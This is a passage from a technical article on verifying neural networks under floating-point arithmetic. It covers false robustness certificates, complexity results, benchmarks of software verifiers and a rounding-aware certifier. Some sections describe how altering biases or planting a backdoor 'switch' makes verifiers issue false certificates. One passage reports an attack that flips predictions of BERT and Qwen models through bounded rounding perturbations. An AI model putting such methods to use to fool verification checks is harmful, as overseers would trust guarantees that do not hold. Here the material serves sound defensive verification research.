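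The standard radii for these models, in Euclidean distance, are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The smallest is about 70,000 times the largest radius in the float32 row, but only about 16 times the largest in float16, which is much less reassuring. The certified points in these pairs are recognisable images, but they are almost on the decision boundary, where few real inputs lie.

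A second search used ordinary test images at the standard radii. It considered only images that a camera could have stored, and ran 200 steps of a gradient-based attack from five starting points for each certified image. It found no failures on the three normally trained models. The search is incomplete, so this doesn't prove that the certificates hold for the running networks, but a short calculation shows why failures should be rare.

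Suppose the certifier accepts an image x because its computed margin exceeds Lε by some slack s. Let x′ be another image in the region. The real margin may fall by less than Lε between x and x′, and c stands for the difference. Let e be the sum of the rounding errors in the two computed margins. Then the computed margin at x′ is at least

s + c − e,

so x′ can refute the certificate only if e is at least s + c. In a normal float32 model e is tiny, and most test images have slack to spare.

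### The same certificates with larger errors

Murray then altered the three models to increase e while leaving s and c almost unchanged. The alteration adds a large constant to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracts its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel over the reals, apart from a small effect on which ReLUs are active. The Lipschitz constants don't depend on the biases.

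In float32 the additions don't cancel exactly. Numbers near 10^6 are 1/16 apart, so adding a constant of 10^6 to a hidden value such as 0.7 rounds it to a multiple of 1/16 before it reaches the output layer. That layer then multiplies and adds these large numbers, which introduces errors in proportion to their size, and subtracting the constant's contribution does not remove these errors. The same rounding occurs in ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24, but here it is mild enough for the classifier to still work.

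The altered MNIST model classifies 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, against 98.40 per cent before. The other two models each lose less than two percentage points. The certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at the standard radius. The search that had found nothing now found false certificates on every model:

| Model | Constant added | Certified test images refuted |
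|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 (0.25% of those certified) |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 (7.9%) |

These numbers are lower bounds, since the search can miss counterexamples. Both images in every pair have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting the certificate to inputs that a camera can produce wouldn't help. More careful arithmetic in the certifier wouldn't help either, because its arithmetic is already exact. The rounding errors come from the network's float32 runs, including the run on x, which produces the margin the certifier tests.

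### What the exact proof leaves unchecked

Murray's search found no test image with a false certificate on the original models, but the same kind of proof led to false certificates for hundreds of images on the altered models. The difference was the size of the rounding errors, which the proof does not account for. Whether these errors are small depends on the model and the number format.

The fact does seem to hold for most ordinarily trained models. Zombori and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in testing a defence against their own backdoor, which multiplies every weight by a random factor close to 1. When they applied it to the original MNIST classifier with relative changes of up to one in a million, the accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent and MIPVerify gave the same verdict on every test image. With changes of up to one in a thousand, the share of images it found vulnerable fell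 only from 4.38 to 4.37 per cent. Rounding errors in a weighted sum act much like small relative changes to the weights, so a network that is robust to these changes should usually be robust to rounding.

Adding the same noise takes little computation and can help find networks that depend on cancelling large numbers. The noise destroys the exact cancellation in the backdoor. About half the time, the switch then stays off permanently and the network is harmless. Otherwise the switch still works, but the solver can now detect it. With noise of one part in a billion, MIPVerify exposed the backdoor on 98.3 per cent of the test images in a network whose switch still worked.

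Murray's altered models should also be sensitive to such noise. When a hidden value is around 10^6, changing the output-layer weight that multiplies it by one part in a million moves a score by about as much as the weight itself. But a network can pass this test and still have false certificates, because random noise produces typical errors and a certificate has to hold for the worst input in its region.

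## What can be decided about each target, and at what cost

Test images and random noise can miss the worst input in a region, but a complete verifier would always determine whether any input there violates the property. A type of question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Whether verification is decidable, and how long it takes, depends on the activation function and on whether the target is real-number or floating-point semantics.

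### ReLU networks over the real numbers

Whether a ReLU network over the reals satisfies a property is decidable if linear inequalities describe both the input region and the outputs that violate the property. An algorithm can run one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, but 100 ReLUs allow about 10^30 patterns.

Checking one pattern is fast. Take the two-neuron network again, with ε = 0.4 around the input (3, 1), and suppose someone suggests that both neurons are active at a counterexample. A linear program then looks for numbers x₁ and x₂ with

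2.6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.4,  0.6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.4,
x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0,  x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0,  2x₁ − 4x₂ < 0.

The first line describes the square. In the second line, two conditions keep both neurons active and the last requires class B to win. The input (2.6, 1.4) satisfies all of them.

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The right activation pattern is therefore short evidence that a counterexample exists, and a computer can check it quickly. Problems whose "yes" answers always have such evidence form the class NP, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP. No evidence that is always this short is known for true properties, so proving one may require ruling out a huge number of patterns.

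### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The problem is also NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) outline the proof in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* and credit it to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange. Earlier papers had claimed the result.

The proof translates instances of a logic problem called 3SAT into networks. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X or not Y or Z", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

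The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, the sum s = x + (1 − y) + z counts the terms that are true, and

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the values of all n clauses and computes ReLU(sum − (n − 1)). Its output is 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

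The network also has to exclude fractions. If every input were 1/2, s would be 1.5 in every clause, and every formula would appear to have a solution. Manino and colleagues exclude fractions with x − ReLU(2x − 1), which, for x from 0 to 1, is zero only at 0 and 1. They point out that an earlier proof relied on a condition that every number in this range satisfies. The verifier must then determine whether some input makes the final neuron output 1 and every fraction check output 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast complete verifier could also solve 3SAT quickly.

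This result describes the hardest cases, but Manino and colleagues report that leading verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks over the real numbers

For smooth activation functions over the reals, it is unclear whether the question is decidable. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In the 1950s he asked whether this is still true if the statements can also use the exponential function.

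A sigmoid network leads directly to such statements, because y = 1/(1 + e^−x) is equivalent to

(e^x + 1) · y = e^x.

An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used this to show that verification is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true.

They also proved, without the conjecture, that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer if e^b is rational for every hidden bias b and the ends of the input intervals meet a similar requirement. Float32 biases are rational, and e raised to a nonzero rational power is irrational, so the theorem doesn't cover any network with a nonzero float32 bias in its hidden layer.

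Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved the converse for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the logarithms in the inverses of sigmoid and tanh cancel to leave

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

where σ is the sigmoid. A verification query can therefore define the logarithm. Because ln a + ln b = ln(ab) for positive numbers, the query can then define the product of two variables, which linear constraints can't do alone. Isac and colleagues use the logarithm and the product to build a restricted exponential function, and an earlier theorem shows that deciding statements about this function is enough to solve Tarski's problem.

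For these four activation functions, verification is therefore decidable exactly when Tarski's theory is. Whether the theory is decidable was still an open question when the paper appeared in 2023. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues prove only that verification is decidable if the theory is, so it could be decidable even if the theory is not.

The difficulty comes from exact ties between the maximum output and the limit set by the property. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 6. If the true maximum is 5.99, a verifier that keeps splitting the region and tightening its bounds will eventually prove the property. If the maximum is exactly 6, it may run forever. Allowing a small error ε in the output removes the problem. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding the output range to within ε is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation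 function, including sigmoid and tanh.

### Finitely many inputs

The fixed-order target is decidable, because a float32 network has finitely many inputs and an algorithm can run it on each one and check the output. This works for any activation function. Tarski's problem doesn't arise, since the program's exponential is a fixed function on a finite set of numbers. The any-order target is also decidable, because each sum has finitely many trees, so an algorithm can check every combination of trees on every input.

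Exhaustive search is practical for a network with one input variable. Manino and colleagues trained 16 networks to approximate a polynomial and found each network's largest error by running it on every float32 number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion values. A second variable with the same range would raise the number of runs per network to about 4.6 × 10^18, which would take 147 years at a billion runs per second.

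### The complexity of finite-width arithmetic

Alsmann and colleagues study networks in any fixed-point or floating-point format. If the format can represent the weights exactly and the specification is linear, finding a counterexample is again NP-complete. The evidence is simpler than over the reals because the counterexample alone is enough, and running the network once checks it. Hardness still follows from the 3SAT network, since its weights and sums are small numbers that any format with enough bits stores exactly.

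Alsmann and colleagues write each layer as a matrix product in the chosen format, don't specify an order of additions and treat every network as a single function. Their theorems are therefore about the fixed-order target. But the argument extends to the any-order target. The evidence is then an input and, for each sum, a tree giving its order of additions. The trees are short enough to write down, and one run of the network still checks the evidence. When its inputs are zeros and ones, the 3SAT network's sums are the same in every order, so this problem is NP-complete too.

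The complexity can rise when the specification is written in bit-vector logic and the problem also states the format's width as a binary number. Bit-vector logic can constrain individual bits, for instance by requiring the last bit of an output to be 1. Writing 1,000,000 in binary takes only 20 digits, but a single value in a million-bit format is a million bits long. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description, and writing it down can take exponential time.

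| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width stated in binary, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, floating-point with a constant number of exponent bits | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated in binary, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

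PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and probably much harder problems. NEXPTIME includes all of PSPACE and allows evidence of exponential length.

The proof of the PSPACE upper bound for fixed-point formats uses a machine that reads the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting from the lowest. The machine must store only the carries, some rounding information and a guessed pattern of active neurons, all of which fit in polynomial memory. Floating-point addition complicates this because the machine has to shift the smaller number to align it with the larger one. If the exponents can be very long, the shift may require the machine to store exponentially many bits. Whether the general floating-point case is also in PSPACE remains open.

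The NP result for linear specifications, with the width written in binary, assumes, as Alsmann and colleagues state, that converting the weights to the format takes polynomial time. This is doubtful for a weight such as 1/3, whose binary digits never end and would fill every bit of a million-bit format. The assumption makes no difference for float32, where the width is always 32.

### What Henzinger and colleagues proved

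The PSPACE-hardness result comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021). According to Alsmann and colleagues, it is widely misread as showing that verification becomes harder once a network uses finite-width numbers. Isac and colleagues, for example, describe the result as showing a large gap in complexity between realistic implementations and ideal mathematical networks.

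PSPACE-hardness requires both the richer specification language and a format width written in binary. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the language, but their own results show that bit-vector specifications remain NP-complete when the weights are already in the format. A float32 network keeps its 32-bit format however large it gets, so the PSPACE-hardness result does not apply to verifying it.

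They conclude that sound tools for finite-width networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead compared with real-valued solvers. This follows only in the weak sense that any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other in polynomial time. The translated problem may be much larger, and a solver that does well on typical cases of one problem may do badly on the other.

### Software verifiers on neural network code

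In practice the difference is large. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark of C programs that Manino and colleagues collected, has 912 programs containing activation functions, single layers or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has a property whose answer is known, 450 of them true and 462 false. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on the programs. These tools check C code and follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic exactly. Each had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

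On average the 2024 versions of these tools gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong answer for 3 per cent. They reached no verdict on the rest. The averages fall sharply from single layers to trained networks:

| Type of program | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
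| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | 9.8% | none |
| Networks that encode logic puzzles | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Approximations of a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | none |
| Hopfield networks, which correct errors in a signal | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | none |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | 0% | none |

Even the single layers have only 2 to 10 inputs. The networks in the last two rows come from VNN-COMP. They have 64 to 512 neurons, which is small by the competition's standards, but CBMC was the only one of the eight software verifiers to solve any of them.

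CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all of which reported violations that don't exist. It reported a violation 426 times and was right in about 72 per cent of those cases. Manino and colleagues caution that some correct verdicts may be lucky guesses. False alarms waste time, but they don't make a verifier unsound. The verifier PeSCo ten times made the more dangerous mistake of declaring a false property true, always on networks that encode logic puzzles.

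ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, made no mistakes and solved 162 programs. Its success on the logic puzzles dropped quickly with size, from every puzzle with 5 variables to only four of the twelve with 8. The 5-variable networks have at most 322 parameters, and a person could check the 32 combinations of true and false by hand. The verifier also has to rule out all the float32 inputs between 0 and 1, which is much more work.

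Some of the errors had more to do with library functions than with the size of the networks. Of the 912 programs, 180 call functions such as the exponential from C's math library, and many tools lack a model of how these functions behave. Supplying MUSL's source code removed almost all the wrong verdicts of CBMC and Pinaka on those programs, but it hardly changed the number of correct ones. ESBMC solved fewer programs with the extra code.

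Progress has been uneven. ESBMC's wrong answers on the present set fell from 295 to none in 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. Its 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but got ten wrong. The 2026 version again gave no wrong answers but solved only 114 programs.

Translating the VNN-COMP problems into C also changed some of the answers. The competition's verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 properties. For two of these, none of the known counterexamples violated the property when Manino and colleagues ran the C program, so they dropped both properties. Manino and colleagues could not exhaustively check the properties that the verifiers had proved, so they had to trust the real-valued proofs.

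### Why exact floating-point reasoning is slow

Fixing the pattern of active neurons simplifies verification much more over the reals than in float32. Over the reals, the network becomes a linear function, which a linear program can handle efficiently regardless of the number of inputs. In float32, the function still has millions of small steps, like those of (x + 2^24) − 2^24, and an exact solver has to locate each one.

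Over the reals, a first-layer neuron of an MNIST network is one linear equation in 784 variables. In float32, it performs 784 multiplications and 784 additions, including the one for the bias, and each of these 1,568 operations can round. The size of each rounding step depends on the exponent of the result, which depends on the input.

Many software verifiers translate such operations into logic on individual bits. Multiplying a variable by a stored float32 weight then becomes a sum of up to 24 shifted copies of the variable's digits, so the neuron's products alone involve up to 18,816 copies. Each addition also requires comparing two exponents, shifting one number, adding, shifting again and rounding. The solver searches for bits that satisfy all this logic, and it can't easily detect that the computation is close to a simple weighted sum.

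Real-valued verifiers depend on that simplicity. Linear bounds summarise a neuron in two inequalities, and branch and bound needs to split only on ReLUs whose state is uncertain. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt both techniques to floating-point arithmetic. They also cite an earlier study in which software verifiers couldn't prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

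### Fixed-point and integer networks

Networks on small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With F fractional bits, the stored integer n stands for n/2^F. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, describe how such a network computes a layer. It multiplies integers, adds the products and the bias, and only then shifts the total back to F fractional bits and rounds down. For a neuron with integer weights w and integer inputs a, the result before the activation function is

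⌊(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b) / 2^F⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the result is too large for the format, the network replaces it with the largest value that fits.

In a worked example by Mistry and colleagues, four inputs contribute 13, 26, −47 and 98, and the bias is −21, for a total of 69. Shifting this right by one bit gives 34.5, which is rounded down to 34 and represents 4.25. The original network, with unrounded weights and inputs, gives 4.402. The error of 0.152 is much larger than in float32, so they consider a proof about the real-valued network inadequate for its fixed-point version.

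The fixed-point version is nevertheless easier to analyse exactly than a float32 network. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of the terms makes no difference as long as the running total fits in the processor's register. The fixed-order and any-order targets then coincide, as they do for the networks in *Spec2Weights*. The neuron also rounds once instead of up to 1,568 times, and always by the same step. Mixed-integer programming can express this with one extra whole-number variable q. If S is the total before the shift, the constraints are

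q ≤ S/2^F,  q ≥ S/2^F − 1 + 2^−F.

Since S is a whole number, only the rounded-down value satisfies both.

Earlier verifiers for such networks used SMT solvers that reason about individual bits. Mistry and colleagues instead encoded the arithmetic for the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and report that their tool was about ten times as fast on most problems that both approaches could solve. The encoding matches the network bit for bit, but rounding errors inside the solver can still produce a false certificate, as they did with MIPVerify.

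### Networks that interval analysis describes exactly

All these costs apply to already trained networks. Another approach is to train a network to be easy to verify, but networks trained to suit simple methods such as interval propagation tend to be less accurate. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, mention that the best provably robust networks classify fewer than 63 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against more than 99 per cent for ordinary networks. They ask whether there is a fundamental limit on what easily verified networks can compute.

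Their theorem shows that there isn't one in floating-point arithmetic. Let f be any function from ℝᵈ to ℝ, continuous or not, and let f̂ be f with its values rounded to the format. Then there is a floating-point network such that, for every box B within [−1, 1]ᵈ, interval analysis of the network returns exactly

[smallest value of f̂ on B, largest value of f̂ on B].

The network adds terms from left to right, adds the bias last and rounds to nearest. The format can be bfloat16 or any standard IEEE format. The activation function must be able to output zero and a value of moderate size, have a point at which it strictly separates lower inputs from higher ones, and not grow too quickly. Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh qualify, as does the identity function.

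The corresponding theorem over the reals is weaker because it covers only continuous functions and guarantees intervals that are arbitrarily close to the true range, but not necessarily equal to it. Other work has proved that an exact match is impossible over the reals even for some simple piecewise-linear functions. In floating point, the intervals have to match the true range on only finitely many boxes.

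The real-valued proof can't simply be reused, because it depends on identities that fail under rounding. One of its building blocks computes the smaller of two numbers as

½(ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)).

For x = 1 and y = 2^-25, float32 rounds both x + y and x − y to 1, and the result is 0 instead of 2^-25.

Hwang and colleagues use rounding to construct layers that map all inputs up to a threshold to one number and all inputs above it to another. Combining these layers gives a function that is nonzero only inside a chosen box, and combining such functions gives one that is nonzero only on a chosen set of inputs. The network then goes through the possible output values in increasing order and adds an increment for each value that f̂ reaches at the input.

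A network of this kind is far too large to build in general. There are about 2.1 billion float32 numbers from −1 to 1 and about 2.3 × 10^18 intervals with two of these numbers as endpoints. The construction may need separate neurons for each interval, even when the network has a single input.

The theorem implies that if some classifier is robust within a given radius of every input in a set, then there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions on that set and that interval analysis can prove robust. The low accuracy of today's provably robust networks therefore doesn't come from a limit on what such networks can represent. It may come from training methods or from limits on network size, which the theorem doesn't address.

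The interval analysis in the theorem also rounds to nearest and adds in the same order as the network, so its proof is about the fixed-order target.

### Every function, for any one order

Park and colleagues drop the requirement to add from left to right, though they consider only the network's outputs, not intervals. Their four-layer result for the identity activation is one case of a general theorem. For a given reduction order and any function from the chosen inputs to floating-point numbers or infinities, some four-layer network computes that function exactly.

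The theorem requires an activation function that can output zero and values of moderate size. It also requires that, for any two different inputs, some first-layer neuron gives different outputs and, in float32, keeps its output within 2^127 on every permitted input. Correctly rounded ReLU, GELU and sine meet both conditions for inputs of magnitude below 2^126, and sigmoid and tanh meet them for all finite float32 inputs. Sigmoid and tanh don't have to be correctly rounded. They can be off by up to 10 ulps for arguments from 0 to 8, as long as each returns exactly zero somewhere and never returns more than twice the true magnitude for arguments of magnitude 1 or more.

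By this theorem, for each order of additions there is a network that computes the function, but its weights may depend on the order. A network built for one order may therefore compute something else under another.

Correctly rounded cosine fails the second condition because it can't separate 0 from 2^-149. If inputs can be as large as 2^26, a weight must be smaller than 2^102, or the product overflows and the cosine returns NaN. Multiplying 2^-149 by such a weight gives less than 2^-47. Adding the bias rounds away a difference that small unless the bias is below about 2^-22 in magnitude, but then the cosine rounds to 1 in float32 for both inputs. Every first-layer neuron thus gives the same output for both inputs, so no later layer can separate them. Park and colleagues show that 1 + x², the hyperbolic cosine and the bell curve e^(−x²/2), which are also flat at zero, fail in the same way.

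The identity function, by contrast, meets the conditions of both theorems. Over the reals, a single linear program can verify an identity network in polynomial time. In float32, Hwang and colleagues' theorem implies that identity networks of a fixed size can compute "and" and a three-way "or", and can test whether an input is 0 or 1. These networks can replace the ReLU parts in the translation of 3SAT, so verifying a float32 network is NP-hard even if it has no ReLU or other nonlinear activation.

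## Carrying a real-number proof over to the executed network

Exact reasoning about float32 execution is slow, whereas verifiers for the real-valued network f can handle far larger models. A short argument carries a proof about f over to the executed network, given a deviation bound, which is a proved upper limit on how far the floating-point scores can be from the real-valued ones.

### The transfer argument

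Suppose the real margin of class A over class B is at least M throughout a region, and each floating-point score lies within D of its real value there. Write s for the real scores and ŝ for the floating-point ones. At every float32 input in the region,

ŝ_A − ŝ_B ≥ (s_A − D) − (s_B + D) = (s_A − s_B) − 2D ≥ M − 2D.

If M is greater than 2D, A scores higher than B at every such input, so the network never switches to B. This argument uses the exact difference between the two computed scores. The program doesn't have to calculate that difference, because it picks a class by comparing scores, and a comparison causes no rounding. If M is 2D or less, the argument is inconclusive, and the prediction may still be safe.

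The same reasoning works for other properties with a numerical limit. To prove that an executed output never exceeds 6, it is enough to prove that the real output never exceeds 6 − D. An existing verifier for real-valued networks can do this with a small change to the property file, as long as its own rounding errors don't make it unsound about f.

The conclusion covers only float32 inputs, which are the only inputs the running network can receive. The proof about f covers every point in the region, including the float32 ones. Both functions receive exactly the same numbers, so there is no error at the input. If a program rounds a sensor reading to float32 first, the region has to contain the rounded reading.

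D has to hold over the whole region, because rounding errors can be much larger at a neighbouring input than at the certified one. Suppose A's score is ReLU(x + 2^24) − 2^24 and B's score is 0.5, for x from 1 to 3. Over the reals, A's score equals x, so its margin is at least 0.5. At x = 2, A's float32 score is exactly 2, so measuring the error only there would give D = 0. But at x = 1, the sum 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so A scores 0 and the network predicts B.

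### The error in one weighted sum

The simplest deviation bound is for a single sum of n products, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. By the standard model, rounding multiplies each product by a factor 1 + d, where |d| is at most the unit roundoff u. Each later addition multiplies everything already in the partial sum by another factor of this kind. There are only n − 1 additions, so no product picks up more than n factors, whatever the shape of the tree. The computed sum is therefore

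w₁x₁(1 + t₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + tₙ),

where each |tᵢ| is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. If nu is less than 1, this is at most

gₙ = nu/(1 − nu),

because (1 + u)ⁿ ≤ e^(nu) ≤ 1/(1 − nu). Subtracting the exact sum gives the bound

error ≤ gₙ(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

It holds for every order of additions. It also holds if the program uses fused multiply-adds, which only remove roundings.

A first-layer neuron of an MNIST network has n = 784. In float32, gₙ is about 4.7 × 10^-5, so if the absolute values of the products add up to 50, the error is at most about 0.0023. Because the bound depends on the absolute values, it can exceed the result when large products cancel. In float16, with u = 2^-11, gₙ is about 0.62 and the bound is about 31, which is too large to be useful for most neurons.

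A bound that covers every order is looser than a bound for a known order. In a balanced tree, each of the 784 products goes through at most 10 additions, so counting the multiplication, there are at most 11 roundings instead of 784. The bound falls to about 0.000033, roughly a seventieth of the any-order figure. Sao and colleagues point out that the any-order bound ignores the tree, so it can't show that one order is more accurate than another.

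Actual errors are usually smaller still, because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a probabilistic bound that treats the errors as random. For a sum with k roundings, the bound is about 4u√k instead of ku, with at least 99.93 per cent confidence. With 784 roundings, that is a seventh of the worst case. Such a bound can help judge whether a result is plausible, but it can't support a certificate because it isn't a guarantee.

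### Errors in later layers

The second layer receives values that are already slightly wrong. Suppose each one is within E of its exact value. ReLU can't make this worse, because it causes no rounding and never moves two numbers further apart. If a neuron in the next layer has n weights and exact inputs hᵢ, the error in its sum is at most

(1 + gₙ) E (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + gₙ(|w₁h₁| + … + |wₙhₙ|).

The first part is the old error multiplied by the weights, and the second is new rounding error. Adding a bias rounds the result once more.

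Suppose every value from the first layer has an error of up to 0.0023. A neuron in the second layer has 128 inputs, weights whose absolute values add up to 4, and products of weights and inputs whose absolute values add up to 50. The weights can increase the first layer's error to about 0.0093, while rounding in the second layer adds only up to 0.0004. If every later layer is similar, the error bound reaches 0.04 after three layers, 0.16 after four and 0.63 after five. Most of the final bound comes from repeatedly multiplying early errors, so the size of the weights matters more than the rounding in any later layer.

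For large models this growth can make the bound useless. Yao and colleagues call it impractical to propagate error bounds through a whole deep network, so they bound each operation separately. To test how much damage errors within these bounds could do, they let an attacker alter every intermediate result up to its worst-case limit. For the text classifier BERT-large, the attacker could switch the prediction to a chosen class in 14.6 to 58.6 per cent of cases, depending on how far that class had been behind the predicted one. For the language model Qwen3-8B, the rates were 6.4 to 12.6 per cent. The attack never succeeded on the image classifier ResNet-152.

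A transfer proof built only from these separate bounds would fail wherever the attack succeeded, even for a region containing a single input. Actual rounding errors may not change those predictions, however. In the two text models, the differences Yao and colleagues measured between graphics processors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) describes a tool for automating this kind of analysis, which propagates rounding errors through a network, including its tanh layers. It concludes that a well-trained classifier that clearly separates its classes is extremely robust to low precision. If good training is measured by test accuracy, Murray's altered models are a counterexample, since they classify almost as well as the originals but have far larger rounding errors.

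### Where the bound stops applying

The derivation assumes that no operation overflows and that every operation uses the stated precision and rounds as the standard model describes. It also leaves out underflow, which adds an error of at most 2^-150 for each float32 product before later roundings.

TF32 violates the assumption about precision. It shortens both the weight and the input, so a product can be wrong by almost one part in 512. If the absolute values of the products sum to 50, the error can approach 0.1, about 40 times the float32 bound. A proof that uses u = 2^-24 would therefore be invalid.

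Matrix units can also break the assumption about individual operations. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used a theorem prover to construct test inputs for NVIDIA's tensor cores and confirmed that these units don't normalise intermediate sums. IEEE addition normalises and rounds after every step, which gives each step its factor of 1 + d, so such hardware needs a different error bound. Murray notes that an error analysis already exists for units that multiply in float16 and add in float32, and suggests building it into the certifier.

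The bound also doesn't cover libraries that compute convolutions by Winograd's method or the fast Fourier transform, which Manino and colleagues mention as sources of additional deviations. In the earlier Winograd example, the direct sum had one nonzero product, 0.5, so the any-order bound on the error is only about 0.00000009, but Winograd's method returned 0, an error of 0.5.

Flushing subnormal numbers to zero does less harm. Murray found that TensorFlow flushes them in float32 and float64 and has no supported way to stop this, so the experiments used NumPy to run the networks. With larger constants for absolute error, the bound covers execution with or without flushing.

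### Murray's certifier

Murray's certifier applies the transfer argument to whole ReLU networks. Like the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, it uses a Lipschitz constant L to bound how fast the real margin can fall. It then bounds the rounding errors over the whole region, measuring each layer's vector of values by its Euclidean length.

For layer k, let rₖ be an upper bound on the length of the exact values, and Dₖ an upper bound on the distance between the exact and the floating-point values. The calculation starts from r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0. Leaving out a tiny term for underflow, the next values are

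rₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ rₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖,

Dₖ = (‖Wₖ‖ + cₖ‖|Wₖ|‖) Dₖ₋₁ + cₖ‖|Wₖ|‖ rₖ₋₁ + u‖bₖ‖.

Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the operator norm, |Wₖ| is the matrix of absolute values, and cₖ = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 for a layer with n inputs. As for a single neuron, the weights scale the old error and rounding adds new error. But the old error now grows by a factor of roughly the operator norm of each layer, which is usually much smaller than a sum of absolute weights.

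These formulas are valid only if nothing overflows, so before computing Dₖ the certifier checks that no product or sum in layer k can exceed the largest finite number. This check uses Dₖ₋₁, because the layer's inputs are floating-point values. The certifier therefore works from the first layer to the last, checking each layer for overflow and then computing its Dₖ.

In the last layer, the certifier computes a bound E on the deviation of the margin between two classes, which takes the place of 2D. It adds the errors of the two scores, since the network rounds them separately and they may not cancel. The certifier needs this bound twice, because it knows the margin at x only from a floating-point run. Let m̂(x) be that margin, E_x the bound at x alone, and E_region the bound over the region. The real margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_x. Anywhere else in the region it is lower by at most Lε,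 and the floating-point margin there is lower by at most another E_region. The certifier accepts x if, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − Lε − E_x − E_region > 0.

For the two-neuron network at (3, 1) with ε = 0.4, the margin is 2 and Lε is about 1.789. The two error bounds add up to about 0.000013 in float32, so the certifier accepts the input. Rounding reduces the largest certifiable radius, about 0.447, by only about 0.000003. In float16 the error bounds total about 0.11, and the largest radius falls to about 0.423.

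Larger networks lose more because rₖ multiplies worst cases at every layer, so it can far exceed the length of the values that actually occur. Before deployment, the certifier can reduce this excess by also running the network in float64, which represents every float32 weight exactly and has very small rounding errors.

The certifier uses the float64 run in two ways. At x, it replaces the worst-case float32 bound on the last hidden layer with the measured distance between the float32 and float64 values, plus a worst-case bound for float64. To cover the whole region rather than x alone, it measures the length of each layer's values at x, then adds the most that any input within ε could change them and the float64 error. It uses this total in place of rₖ when calculating the deviation bounds. The result is still a proof because every measurement comes with a bound on its error.

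### Certificates kept and lost

Murray tested the certifier on six float32 networks. Three are the image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues used. HIGGS-1024 separates two kinds of particle collision from 28 features, and the two EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters, with 62 classes in ByClass and 47 in Balanced. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified:

| Model | Radius ε | Real-number target | Float32, worst-case bounds | Float32, with float64 measurements |
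|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

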